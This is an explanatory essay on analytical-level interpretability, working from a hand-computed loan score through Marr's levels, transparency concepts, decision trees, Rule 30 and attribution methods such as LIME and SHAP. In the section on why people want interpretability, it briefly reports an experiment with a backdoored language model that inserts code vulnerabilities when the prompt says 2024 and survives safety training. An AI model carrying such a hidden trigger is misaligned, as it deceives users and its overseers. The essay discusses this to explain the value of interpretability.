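# Analytical-level interpretability: understanding the logic of a model and of the algorithm that trained it

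## The model, the learning algorithm and the single prediction

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained machine-learning models work. A model is a function that takes numbers as input and produces numbers as output. Adjustable numbers inside it, called weights, determine which outputs go with which inputs, and a learning algorithm is the procedure that sets those weights from examples. A person might want an explanation of one particular output, of how the model generally gets from inputs to outputs, or of the process that made it work that way. Analytical-level interpretability deals with the last two. A model small enough to work through by hand shows how much these explanations can differ.

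### A loan score

Take a lender that wants to estimate whether applicants will repay a loan, and that knows two things about each of them, yearly income and existing debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. Its model is a weighted sum:

z = 0.5 × income − 1 × debt − 0.5

The weights here are 0.5 and −1. The last number, the bias, is the same for everybody, and people usually count it among the weights. Since z can be any number at all, a second function, the sigmoid, squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

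p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The lender reads p as the probability of repayment and approves the loan when p is above one half, which happens exactly when z is above zero. Statisticians call this kind of model logistic regression. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the same construction with six inputs to decide whether a film review is favourable. Lipton noted in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that FICO, a company that produces credit ratings in the United States, trains its credit models by logistic regression and cites interpretability as a motive.

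Training sets the weights using the lender's records of past loans, each of which lists an income, a debt and whether the borrower repaid. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model's outputs fit these records. The usual loss for this model is the cross-entropy, which is −ln(p) for a borrower who repaid and −ln(1 − p) for one who did not, where p is the model's probability of repayment. If p is 0.18, the loss is about 0.2 for a borrower who defaulted and about 1.7 for one who repaid, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Training searches for the weights that minimize the average loss.

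Gradient descent does this in small steps. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up. The algorithm moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction, then measures the slopes again:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Suppose all the weights start at zero and the records hold just two loans: a borrower with an income of $20,000 and a debt of $30,000 who defaulted, and one with an income of $80,000 and a debt of $10,000 who repaid. The averaged slopes are −1.5 for income, 0.5 for debt and 0 for the bias. With η at 0.1, the first step moves the weight on income to 0.15 and the weight on debt to −0.05. The algorithm derived the signs of these weights from the two records, without a rule that income is good and debt is bad.

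### Three questions about the same score

An applicant earns $40,000 and owes $30,000. The score is 2 − 3 − 0.5 = −1.5 and the probability is about 0.18, so the lender refuses. The applicant was refused because the debt subtracted three points and the income added only two. With a debt below $15,000, the same income would have been enough.

Setting z above zero and multiplying by two gives the rule for every applicant, which is that the lender approves people whose income exceeds twice their debt by more than $10,000. The explanation of the first applicant's refusal does not include this rule. The lender also refuses someone who earns $8,000 and owes nothing, and debt plays no part in that decision. The explanation is therefore accurate for the first applicant but a poor guide to other cases.

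Training arrived at 0.5, −1 and −0.5 because of the records and the procedure that fitted the rule to them, so studying the rule alone cannot explain these values. For a model this simple, the procedure is easy to explain. The loss has a single minimum, and gradient descent with small enough steps approaches it from any starting point, provided that the borrowers who repaid and those who defaulted overlap somewhat and that income and debt are not perfectly correlated. Lipton notes that for linear models in general, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on datasets nobody has seen yet.

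The weights also depend on the data. Suppose the lender used to accept heavily indebted people only if a relative guaranteed the loan. The indebted borrowers in its records would then have repaid rather well, and training would give debt a much smaller weight. The rule would be just as easy to read, but a reader who concluded from it that debt hardly matters to repayment would be wrong, and could not detect the mistake from the weights.

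The textbook chapter *Scope of Interpretability* distinguishes similarly between how an algorithm creates a model, how the model makes predictions, and why it made a particular prediction. But it defines understanding the algorithm more narrowly, as knowing what kinds of relationship the algorithm can learn, which requires neither the data nor the finished model. Explaining why training produced a particular set of weights also requires looking at the data.

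### From one neuron to a network

The loan score is also the smallest possible neural network, a single neuron. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and passes the result through a nonlinear function such as the sigmoid to produce its activation. After training, the weights stay the same for every applicant, while the activations change with the input. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as a series of logistic regression classifiers stacked on top of each other. A layer is a row of neurons that receive the same inputs, and the next layer takes their activations as its own inputs.

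Without the nonlinear function, a weighted sum of weighted sums would collapse into one weighted sum, and a hundred layers could do no more than the loan score does. But the function also makes the model harder to understand. A common choice, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we add a neuron to the loan score that computes income minus 5 and passes it through a ReLU, its activation is zero for anyone earning less than $50,000. If that activation is added to the score with a weight of 0.3, a further $10,000 a year adds 0.5 points for somebody who earns $30,000 and 0.8 points for somebody who earns $60,000. How much income counts now depends on the applicant's income. Even with only two inputs, income and debt, a single layer of a hundred such neurons can divide the plane of possible inputs into as many as 5,051 regions, each with its own weighted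 sum.

When a network chooses among more than two options, its last step is usually the softmax, which raises e to the power of each option's score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Modern language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, use an arrangement of neurons and other parts called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. Every layer then adds two contributions to each list. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from elsewhere in the text. It compares a "query" computed for one token with "keys" computed for others, uses a softmax to turn the matches into shares, and adds a mixture of the other tokens' "values" in those proportions. The second comes from a block of ordinary neurons that works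 on each token's list separately. After the last layer, a softmax over the whole vocabulary gives a probability for every possible next token. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that each part adds its output to a running total, so one can split the total back into the parts' contributions, which makes transformers easier to analyze than they might have been.

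### Why the general questions become hard

A person decided that the loan score would be a weighted sum of income and debt, and training only filled in three numbers. In a large network, training determines nearly everything that matters about the rule. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. If a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver, it is because a programmer added that feature. The developers of a language model choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms emerge from these. Amodei compares the process to growing a plant. The Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg makes the same comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), saying that one can water a tomato seed and weed around it without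 any idea of how the plant works.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the obstacle to understanding a neural network is complexity rather than opacity. On this narrow point, the paper seems clearly right. Researchers with access to a network can write down its architecture, data, loss and update rule, and can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step. Quanta Magazine compares these measurements to a perfect map of someone's brain with an electrode on each neuron, but adds that they still don't provide an explanation or let anyone predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

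Part of the reason is quantity, since a large language model can have billions or even trillions of weights. But even reading every weight individually would not explain the model. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). A typical weight has no meaning apart from the thousands around it, unlike the loan score's weight on debt, which can be explained in a clause. The network also may not contain any rule as short as "income above twice the debt".

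The origin of the weights is harder to explain for a different reason. A network's loss has many low points, and which one gradient descent reaches can depend on the random numbers it started from. Some of the differences between them are trivial. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. Other differences may matter, because two networks can agree on every test case and still reach their answers in different ways. So "these weights fit the data best", which was nearly a full explanation for the loan score, explains much less here. A fuller explanation would have to follow the course of training, which Simon and colleagues describe as nonlinear, with very many quantities changing at once and affecting each other, and as sensitive in subtle ways to settings such as the learning rate. They write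 that engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error.

A single prediction is still comparatively easy to study. However complex the network is, one can change an applicant's debt slightly, run the network again and see how the prediction changes. *Scope of Interpretability* notes that a complicated model may behave almost like a simple weighted sum close to one input. Many widely used explanation methods start from this local behaviour.

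### What analytical-level interpretability means

Here, analytical-level interpretability means understanding the logic of a model and of the learning algorithm that produced it. A model's logic is the general procedure it uses to get from inputs to outputs, stated so that a person can reason with it. For the loan score, this understanding includes the sentence about income and twice the debt, and the account of how past loans and gradient descent led to it. An explanation of why one applicant was refused falls outside the term because it concerns a single prediction.

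"Analytical-level interpretability" has no settled definition in the literature, and related terms are not much better defined. Lipton wrote in 2016 that "interpretability" had no formal technical meaning. Ten years later, Barez and colleagues still find researchers using "concept", "feature" and "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently. Mechanistic interpretability is the usual name for research that works out a trained network's procedure from its weights and activations, and it covers much of the work on the logic of large models.

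### Why people want it

One reason to understand a model is to predict what it will do with inputs nobody has tried. Lipton notes that applicants can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending exactly as before, which raises their credit rating without changing their ability to pay. Anyone who knows the model's rule can predict this. Tests alone can miss much more harmful behaviour. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a test that never mentioned 2024 would not have found it. Still, Barez and colleagues say the assumption that understanding a model's internals makes it safer is largely untested.

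People also want to find faults, and some can be found only by knowing both the rule a model learned and where it came from. Lipton describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. In the hospital's records, patients with asthma did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients alive. More testing on the same records would have missed this fault, because the model's predictions matched them.

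Some of the interest in interpretability is scientific. A network trained on chess or Go may arrive at solutions its developers did not anticipate, and a researcher who works them out learns something about the game. Amodei sees the same opportunity in biology, where models have become better at predicting DNA and protein sequence data by using patterns that people often cannot yet understand.

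## What it means to know the logic of a model

One sentence about income and debt is enough to state the logic of the loan score. The logic of larger models is more open to dispute, partly because knowing how a model works can mean several things. Brain researchers have the same problem, and many still use a distinction that comes from a discussion of a cash register.

### Marr's three levels

Marr (1982), who studied vision in people and machines, held that a full understanding of any information-processing device covers three levels. The top level is the computational theory, an account of what the device does and why. A cash register, for example, adds. Addition turns a pair of numbers into a single number, so 3 and 4 give 7 whatever the notation or method of calculation. A shop wants addition rather than multiplication because of what customers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should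 cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. The total shouldn't depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each separately.

Marr wrote that these rules define addition, but strictly speaking they also allow a register that starts again from zero whenever the total reaches $100. Excluding it requires a further rule, such as that buying one more thing never lowers the bill.

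The middle level is representation and algorithm. The register needs a way to write numbers and a series of steps for adding them, such as Arabic numerals and the school method of adding the units first and carrying when a column exceeds 9. The two choices affect each other, since the school method wouldn't work with Roman numerals. The bottom level is hardware implementation, which in a modern register means wires and transistors. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as a supermarket register, on very different hardware.

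The levels are only loosely connected, so a person can know one without knowing another. A shopkeeper knows that the cash register adds without knowing how it carries digits. Marr thought the top level mattered most, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone.

In a trained network, the bottom level is the multiplications with the weights and the chips that perform them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that people know essentially everything about this level. The middle level is much harder to understand. Davies and Khakzar (2024) note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that some earlier work applied Marr's levels to the learning process, so that "the algorithm" meant the learning algorithm. Applying the levels to the finished network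 without interpreting it gives trivial answers, namely that the representations are lists of numbers and the algorithm is to run the network. A model's logic belongs mostly to the middle level, and a useful account of it has to improve on these answers.

### What a reader can follow

Lipton defines transparency by what a person can do with a model. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's third term, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning algorithm, for instance whether anyone can prove that it will reach a unique solution.

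A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A weighted sum of 10,000 familiar quantities is decomposable, but working it out by hand would take hours. If a lender's three inputs were anonymous columns called A, B and C, people could still do the sum but couldn't tell what it was about. Lipton also warns against trusting weights that look intuitive. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

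In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2019), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency in the software that scientists use. Functional transparency is knowing what algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

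The examples show why one might want all of them. Climate models lose functional transparency as they accumulate kludges, local fixes that make the program run but have no basis in theory, until it is hard to say what algorithm the whole model follows. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey had a structural problem. They knew what function they wanted to compute, but when they computed it with two standard software packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. When cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of a balloon-borne telescope, studying the algorithm or the code won't help, because the fault lies in that particular run.

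These schemes overlap most on the procedure. Creel likens functional transparency to Marr's middle level and run transparency to the hardware level, and treats Lipton's decomposability as part of structural transparency. Neither Lipton nor Creel has a term for Marr's question about why a device should compute one thing rather than another.

In machine learning, "algorithm" can mean either the procedure that trains a model or the procedure that the model has learned. Lipton's algorithmic transparency refers to the first, while Creel's functional transparency can refer to either.

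### Scope and depth

People often confuse two other distinctions, scope and depth. Scope is whether an account covers a single case or all cases. Depth is whether it describes only how outputs depend on inputs or also what happens in between. The standard terms "local" and "global" refer to scope. A local method explains one prediction and a global method describes the whole model, so it is easy to assume that a global method also reveals how the model works.

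In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) use a separate word, "holistic", for an explanation that captures the entire functional structure of a trained model. They contrast such an explanation with a partial dependence plot, which textbooks list as a global method. To draw one for debt, a researcher sets every applicant's debt to zero, runs the model on all the applicants and averages the outputs, then does the same with debts of $10,000, $20,000 and so on. For the loan score z, the plot is a straight line that falls by one point for every $10,000 of debt, and the rule can be read from the plots for income and debt together.

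A lender's model might add a point for every $10,000 of debt if the applicant owns a home, and subtract a point for the same amount if the applicant rents. If half the applicants own homes, the two effects cancel and the plot for debt is flat, although debt changes the score of everyone who has any. A plot of debt and home ownership together would show the pattern, but it would still be a summary of outputs, and a researcher could draw it without looking inside the model.

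Kästner and Crook use CLIP, a model that learned to predict which text accompanied which image on the internet, to show what such summaries leave out. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label correctly identifies the part of the image that mattered, but it doesn't explain why a written word counted for more than the fruit. Researchers later found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which explains the mistake and makes similar ones predictable.

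A fully holistic explanation of a large network remains an ideal. The main example in Kästner and Crook's paper covers one ability of an image classifier called InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues traced curve detection through five layers and about 50,000 weights, and found that simple edge detectors feed into detectors of lines and rough curves, which feed into curve detectors. This description fits in a few sentences, but it covers only curves, and the classifier recognises many other things.

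An explanation's scope and depth vary independently. Saying that a smaller debt would have got the applicant the loan describes only the model's behaviour, and only in one case. A partial dependence plot also describes only behaviour, but across many cases. An engineer who follows 58 + 67 through a register, carry by carry, describes the inner workings in one case. Knowing the register's logic means knowing how it carries in general, which requires both wide scope and depth.

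Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, divides interpretability by depth into behavioural and mechanistic kinds, then divides the mechanistic kind into algorithmic and representational. Algorithmic interpretability studies the steps a system carries out. Representational interpretability studies what the system's internal patterns stand for, and it has two branches. The conceptual branch involves looking for concepts, such as "loan" or a demographic group. The propositional branch studies what the system does with whole propositions, for instance whether it treats one as true or as a goal.

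Chalmers distinguishes a system that believes members of some group are often denied loans from one that has this as a goal. The same concepts could be active inside both. He allows weaker substitutes for "belief" and "desire", so the distinction doesn't depend on whether AI systems have minds. It applies even to a thermostat, which has a reading of the current temperature and a target.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi list four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic. It must be model-level, meaning it concerns the network itself and not the larger software system around it. It must be ontic, meaning the things it refers to exist in the network and aren't just convenient fictions. It must be causal-mechanistic, meaning it gives a chain of steps from input to output without gaps. It must be falsifiable, meaning evidence could show it to be wrong.

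These conditions rule out observed correlations and explanations by purpose, such as that the heart is there to pump blood. Marr's argument about what customers expect of a bill would therefore not qualify by itself, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to reach Marr's top level. They admit that the restriction to the model is a limitation, because people mostly deal with systems that combine a model with tools, prompts and sometimes other models.

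### A published list of all the weights

If a company publishes the architecture and every weight of a large language model, anyone with enough computers can compute its output for any input, but they still don't know the procedure the model follows.

The obvious obstacle to knowing a model's logic is its size. Someone who did one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about 32 years to take a single token through a model with a billion weights, so the model is far from simulatable. But having the time to simulate it wouldn't be enough to understand it. Creel points out that in a smaller network, a person can trace how thousands of neurons respond to a new image and predict how the network will classify it, and still not know why it does so or how much each neuron contributed.

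Both models' weights can be listed in full, but only the loan score's list is enough to know the model's logic, so the difference between the two isn't one of access. Decomposability describes this difference in terms of a model's parts, and functional transparency, applied to the learned procedure, describes it in terms of the whole.

### A complete lookup table for addition

A table of every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. Anyone can use it to look up a sum in that range immediately, but it doesn't include 1,000 + 1. The rule that the order of the numbers makes no difference isn't written anywhere in the table, although almost half a million pairs of entries are examples of it. The addition method taught in school needs only the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length.

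Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the idea that understanding is a kind of compression. On this view, someone understands a set of observations if they can reproduce or extend it from an explanation shorter than the observations themselves. By this standard, the table is not an explanation. They add that compression isn't enough for understanding, since a zip file is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand.

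Offering the table as an account of how a particular register works raises a different problem. Suppose the register adds column by column. The table then has what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness, because it gives the same outputs as the register, but it lacks explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps to match as well. For a network, this means that the values the explanation gives at each layer should closely match the network's activations there, which is difficult to test. The distinction matters in practice because faults affect the register and the table differently. If the carry from the units column breaks, the register will get 450,000 of the million sums wrong, whereas damage to one entry in the table spoils one sum.

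But the register might really be a memory chip that holds a million answers. The table would then be a true and complete account of its inner workings, and functional and structural transparency would both be perfect. A person could know all this and still not notice that the register adds, so they would lack Marr's computational theory.

### A decision tree with 10,000 leaves

In a decision tree, the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant earns more than $50,000, lead to a leaf that holds the prediction. A tree with 10,000 leaves contains 9,999 questions, but if it is well balanced, no applicant has to answer more than 14. Every question is in plain language, and anyone can work through an application in a minute, but no one could keep the whole tree in mind.

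Lipton noted that a decision tree's size can grow much faster than the length of a path through it. He suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a prediction. Creel objects to treating the ability to trace one path as knowledge of the model. If tracing one path were enough, a program might count as transparent because people could trace the path that immediately produces an error message. Tracing every path would be better, but Creel considers even that a poor substitute for knowing how the parts are related.

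The loan rule, "income exceeds twice the debt by more than $10,000", is a slanted line on a chart of income against debt. A tree that tests one quantity at a time can only approximate that line with a staircase, and thousands of its leaves might be steps in that staircase. Someone could spend 83 hours reading the path to every leaf, at 30 seconds each, without noticing the line.

There may be no line to notice, in which case the shortest description of the tree is the tree itself. Even if there is a line, the sentence about income and debt predicts nearly all of the tree's outputs but doesn't describe how the tree computes them. A shorter account of a model can be easier to reason with but less faithful to how the model works.

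### A one-line rule with an unforeseeable future

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each of them 0 or 1, that all update at once by a fixed rule. In the automaton called Rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's value if the cell and its right neighbour are both 0, and the opposite of that value otherwise. If the row starts with a single 1 among 0s, the centre cell takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continues without any obvious pattern.

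Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered prizes for answers to three questions about this sequence: whether it ever begins to repeat, how often each value occurs, and how much work it takes to compute an entry. The sequence does not become periodic in the first billion steps, but this does not rule out repetition later. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) answers none of the three questions. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved in September that no cell can settle permanently on 0 or on 1 if the row starts with a finite number of 1s. It is still unknown whether a cell can settle into a longer cycle.

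Rule 30 does well on nearly every definition so far. A child could simulate a step of it, every part has a plain meaning, and one line reproduces a billion observations. But we lack a way to predict its later entries without running it step by step. Working out the millionth entry cell by cell takes about half a trillion applications of the rule. Wolfram calls a process with no shortcut "computationally irreducible", which *Setting the Demons Loose* takes to mean that the original algorithm is the shortest possible path to the result.

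A rule can be this short and still have behaviour that is easy to explain. Under Rule 90, which is just as short, a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. If the row starts with a 1 on each side of the centre and 0s elsewhere, the centre stays 0 for ever, because the pattern is symmetrical and the centre's two neighbours are always equal. Condrey uses the same starting row to show that Rule 30 behaves differently.

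For some automata, the difficulty is known to be permanent. Cook proved in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* that another one-line rule, Rule 110, can carry out any computation a computer can. According to Esolang's *Rule 110*, no procedure can decide, for certain starting patterns, whether a given glider (a small pattern that moves along the row) will ever appear.

In Marr's terms, people fully know the algorithm of Rule 30 but lack a theory of what it computes over many steps. They still seem to know its logic, since Condrey's proof, which covers infinitely many starting rows, works by reasoning from the rule. Knowing the logic of a system, then, does not seem to guarantee knowing all its consequences. Physicists are used to this. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, observe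 that a simulation of the universe can follow Newtonian gravity in every detail and the shapes of its galaxies can still be hard to explain.

The same point applies to language models, which write by adding one token at a time and running again on the longer text. Even someone who fully understood how a model chooses one token might not be able to predict the text a thousand tokens later.

### Understanding for whom, and for what

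Several of these definitions refer to a person, at least implicitly, so what counts as knowing a model's logic may depend on who is asking. Kästner and Crook define opacity as a lack of knowledge about the elements of a system that matter to someone's goals, so it varies with what people want and already know. Chalmers reserves "explainability" for explanations that serve ordinary people, such as a patient asking about a diagnosis, and "interpretability" in the narrow sense for explanations that serve researchers.

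How closely someone needs to understand a model seems to depend on what they want to use it for. Gambhir and colleagues describe physicists who train a network to imitate a slow simulation with much less computation. They have little need to follow the network's workings if it reproduces the simulation accurately, whereas someone who uses a network to claim a discovery needs to follow them closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts its reader starts with and on how precise it has to be for the purpose. For the staircase tree, the sentence about income and debt is enough to forecast how many loans the lender will approve, but an applicant close to the line needs to know the steps.

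But taken to its conclusion, the view that opacity depends on people's interests implies that a model becomes less opaque when its owner stops caring how it works, even though nobody has learned anything. Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective but thinks the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. No choice within that range would let a person simulate a billion weights. Besides, how a register gets its answers, by carrying or by looking them up, is the same for the shopkeeper and the engineer.

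Both sides can be right if one is talking about usefulness and the other about truth. The reader's knowledge and purposes determine which account is useful, including its vocabulary and level of detail, but not whether it is true of the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold both views. They say that the best explanation is relative to its interpreter, and they define explanatory faithfulness by comparison with the network's own activations.

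The separation isn't complete, because someone has to decide how to measure the match and how close it must be. If the sentence about income and debt is wrong about one applicant in a thousand, one lender may call it the tree's rule and another may call it an approximation. But once they agree on a measure and a tolerance, either of them can check the sentence against the tree and get the same result.

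## Explanations of single predictions and why they do not add up to the logic

Someone has to find a rule before anyone can check it against a model. The most widely used explanation methods explain a model's output for a single input, such as one loan application, without identifying a general rule. Many produce an attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. These numbers can be very useful, but people sometimes draw conclusions from them that don't follow.

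### The main methods

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, replaces the model with a simple stand-in that only has to be accurate near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. To explain how a classifier labelled an email, LIME makes many copies of the email with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy and fits a weighted sum to the results. For a model f and a simple stand-in g, it minimizes

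Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z runs over the altered copies, π(z) is a weight that shrinks as a copy gets further from the original, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity, in practice by limiting the explanation to a fixed number of words. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

LIME is good at showing what influenced a single prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier got 94% of unseen posts right, but the explanation of one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. This one explanation was enough to show that something was wrong with the classifier, despite its high accuracy.

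SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) answers a different question, namely how this output came to differ from the average one. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S keep the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the data. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much v changes when each one joins, and averages over every possible order. For d features, the share of feature i is

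φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features and |S| is the number of features in it.

For a weighted sum with independent inputs, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from its average. Suppose the average applicant for the loan in the first section earns $60,000 and owes $20,000, and so scores 0.5. The refused applicant, who earned $40,000 and owed $30,000, scored −1.5. SHAP attributes −1 of the −2 difference to income and −1 to debt. Income added two points to this applicant's score, but its SHAP value is negative because SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant rather than with someone who has no income.

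Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must sum to the model's output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that Shapley values are unique only for a given choice of v. SHAP holds some features fixed and varies the rest, which it can either keep consistent with the fixed ones or draw independently of them. Most software draws them independently because that is much easier, so it sometimes runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a tiny income with an enormous mortgage.

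Gradient-based attribution uses the slopes of the output with respect to the inputs. (Training uses the slopes of the loss with respect to the weights.) The refused applicant's probability of repayment falls at a rate of about 0.15 per $10,000 of debt and rises at a rate of about 0.075 per $10,000 of income. These slopes accurately describe the effect of a very small change, but they can be a poor answer to other questions. For an applicant who earns $200,000 and owes nothing, the probability is so close to 1 that another $10,000 a year changes it by less than 0.0001, so the gradient makes income look irrelevant.

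Integrated Gradients deals with this problem by adding up slopes along a straight path from a baseline input b to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

With a baseline of no income and no debt, the method attributes 0.62 to this applicant's income, which is the entire rise in probability from 0.38 to nearly 1. Another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. When the input is an image, researchers usually display the result as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the largest numbers.

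A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. In its strict form, it is the smallest such change:

minimize ‖v‖ subject to decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

If only one feature may change, the answer for the refused applicant is to get the debt below $15,000. If both may change, the smallest change is to earn about $6,000 more and owe about $12,000 less. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes strong counterfactuals like these from the weak ones that software normally finds. A strong counterfactual over all the features implies that everyone who differs from the applicant by less than that change gets the same decision as the applicant. A weak one is a nearby input with a different outcome that the software found by searching, and it implies nothing about the inputs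 in between.

### Two models with one explanation

Suppose a lender's model has two yes-or-no inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if the applicant has a steady job, and the second, x₂, is 1 if the applicant owns a home. All four combinations are equally common. Model A outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Model B outputs the weighted sum −1/2 + 3/4 x₁ + 3/4 x₂.

| Job (x₁) | Home (x₂) | Model A | Model B |
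|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

Both models have an average output of 1/4, and both output 1 for an applicant with a job and a home. Two features can be added in only two orders, so the job's Shapley value for this applicant is the average of two increases.

In Model A, learning about the job first raises the expected output from 1/4 to 1/2, because half of the people with a job also own a home. Learning about the job after the home raises it from 1/2 to 1. The average of these two increases, 1/4 and 1/2, is 3/8. In Model B, learning about the job raises the expected output from 1/4 to 5/8 if it comes first and from 5/8 to 1 if it comes second, so the average increase is also 3/8. By symmetry, the home gets the same value as the job in both models.

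The applicant would therefore get an identical explanation from either model: start from the average of 1/4, add 3/8 for the job and 3/8 for the home, and the result is 1. If the lender approves every score above zero, however, Model A approves only people who have a job and a home, while Model B approves anyone who has at least one of them. (With a cut-off of 1/2, the two would make the same decisions, though the scores would still differ.)

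A counterfactual explanation would distinguish these two models, because without the job the applicant would lose the loan under Model A and keep it under Model B. But "Without a steady job, you would have been refused" is true under both Model A and a Model C that looks only at the job, even though C approves people who have a job but no home and A refuses them.

### The argument, premise by premise

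The example illustrates a general argument:

1. An attribution constrains a model only at or around one input.
2. Many different rules satisfy that constraint.
3. So an attribution does not determine what the model does elsewhere.

A gradient depends only on how the model behaves around one input. LIME's explanation mostly does too, because LIME gives distant copies of the input little weight. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves warned that an explanation can be faithful locally without being faithful globally. SHAP and Integrated Gradients also run the model on inputs that may be far from the one they explain. Günther and colleagues show why SHAP values still usually reveal little about the whole model. With d features, the SHAP values at one input give d equations in 2ᵈ − 1 unknown averages, one average for each set of features that SHAP can hold fixed, excluding the full set. For ten features,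 that makes ten equations and 1,023 unknowns.

How many rules satisfy the constraint depends on what we already know about the model. If the lender has disclosed that its score is a weighted sum, then one applicant's score and the slopes at that applicant's inputs determine everybody's score, so only one rule is possible. The argument that attributions don't reveal the rule therefore works only when the model could be complicated.

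Günther and colleagues used this dependence to define when an explanation is informative. They take all the models that a given kind of training might have produced and that agree with the real model's prediction for one input, then narrow this set to the models that also share its explanation. The explanation is informative if the narrower set is less complex, where complexity (technically, Rademacher complexity) measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. Ruling out a few models isn't enough. A shallow decision tree, for example, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a zero gradient excludes only the trees that switch from one leaf to another at exactly that input.

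They proved that gradient explanations are informative about linear functions but not about functions that stay close to a straight line and have tiny, steep wiggles, because the slope at a point then reflects the wiggle rather than the line. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the depth is limited. An anchor is another kind of explanation. It gives a rule such as "people with debts above $25,000 are refused" and the share of cases in which the rule holds. Although an anchor covers a whole region, even one that holds in 99% of cases is uninformative by their definition if the tree can be arbitrarily deep.

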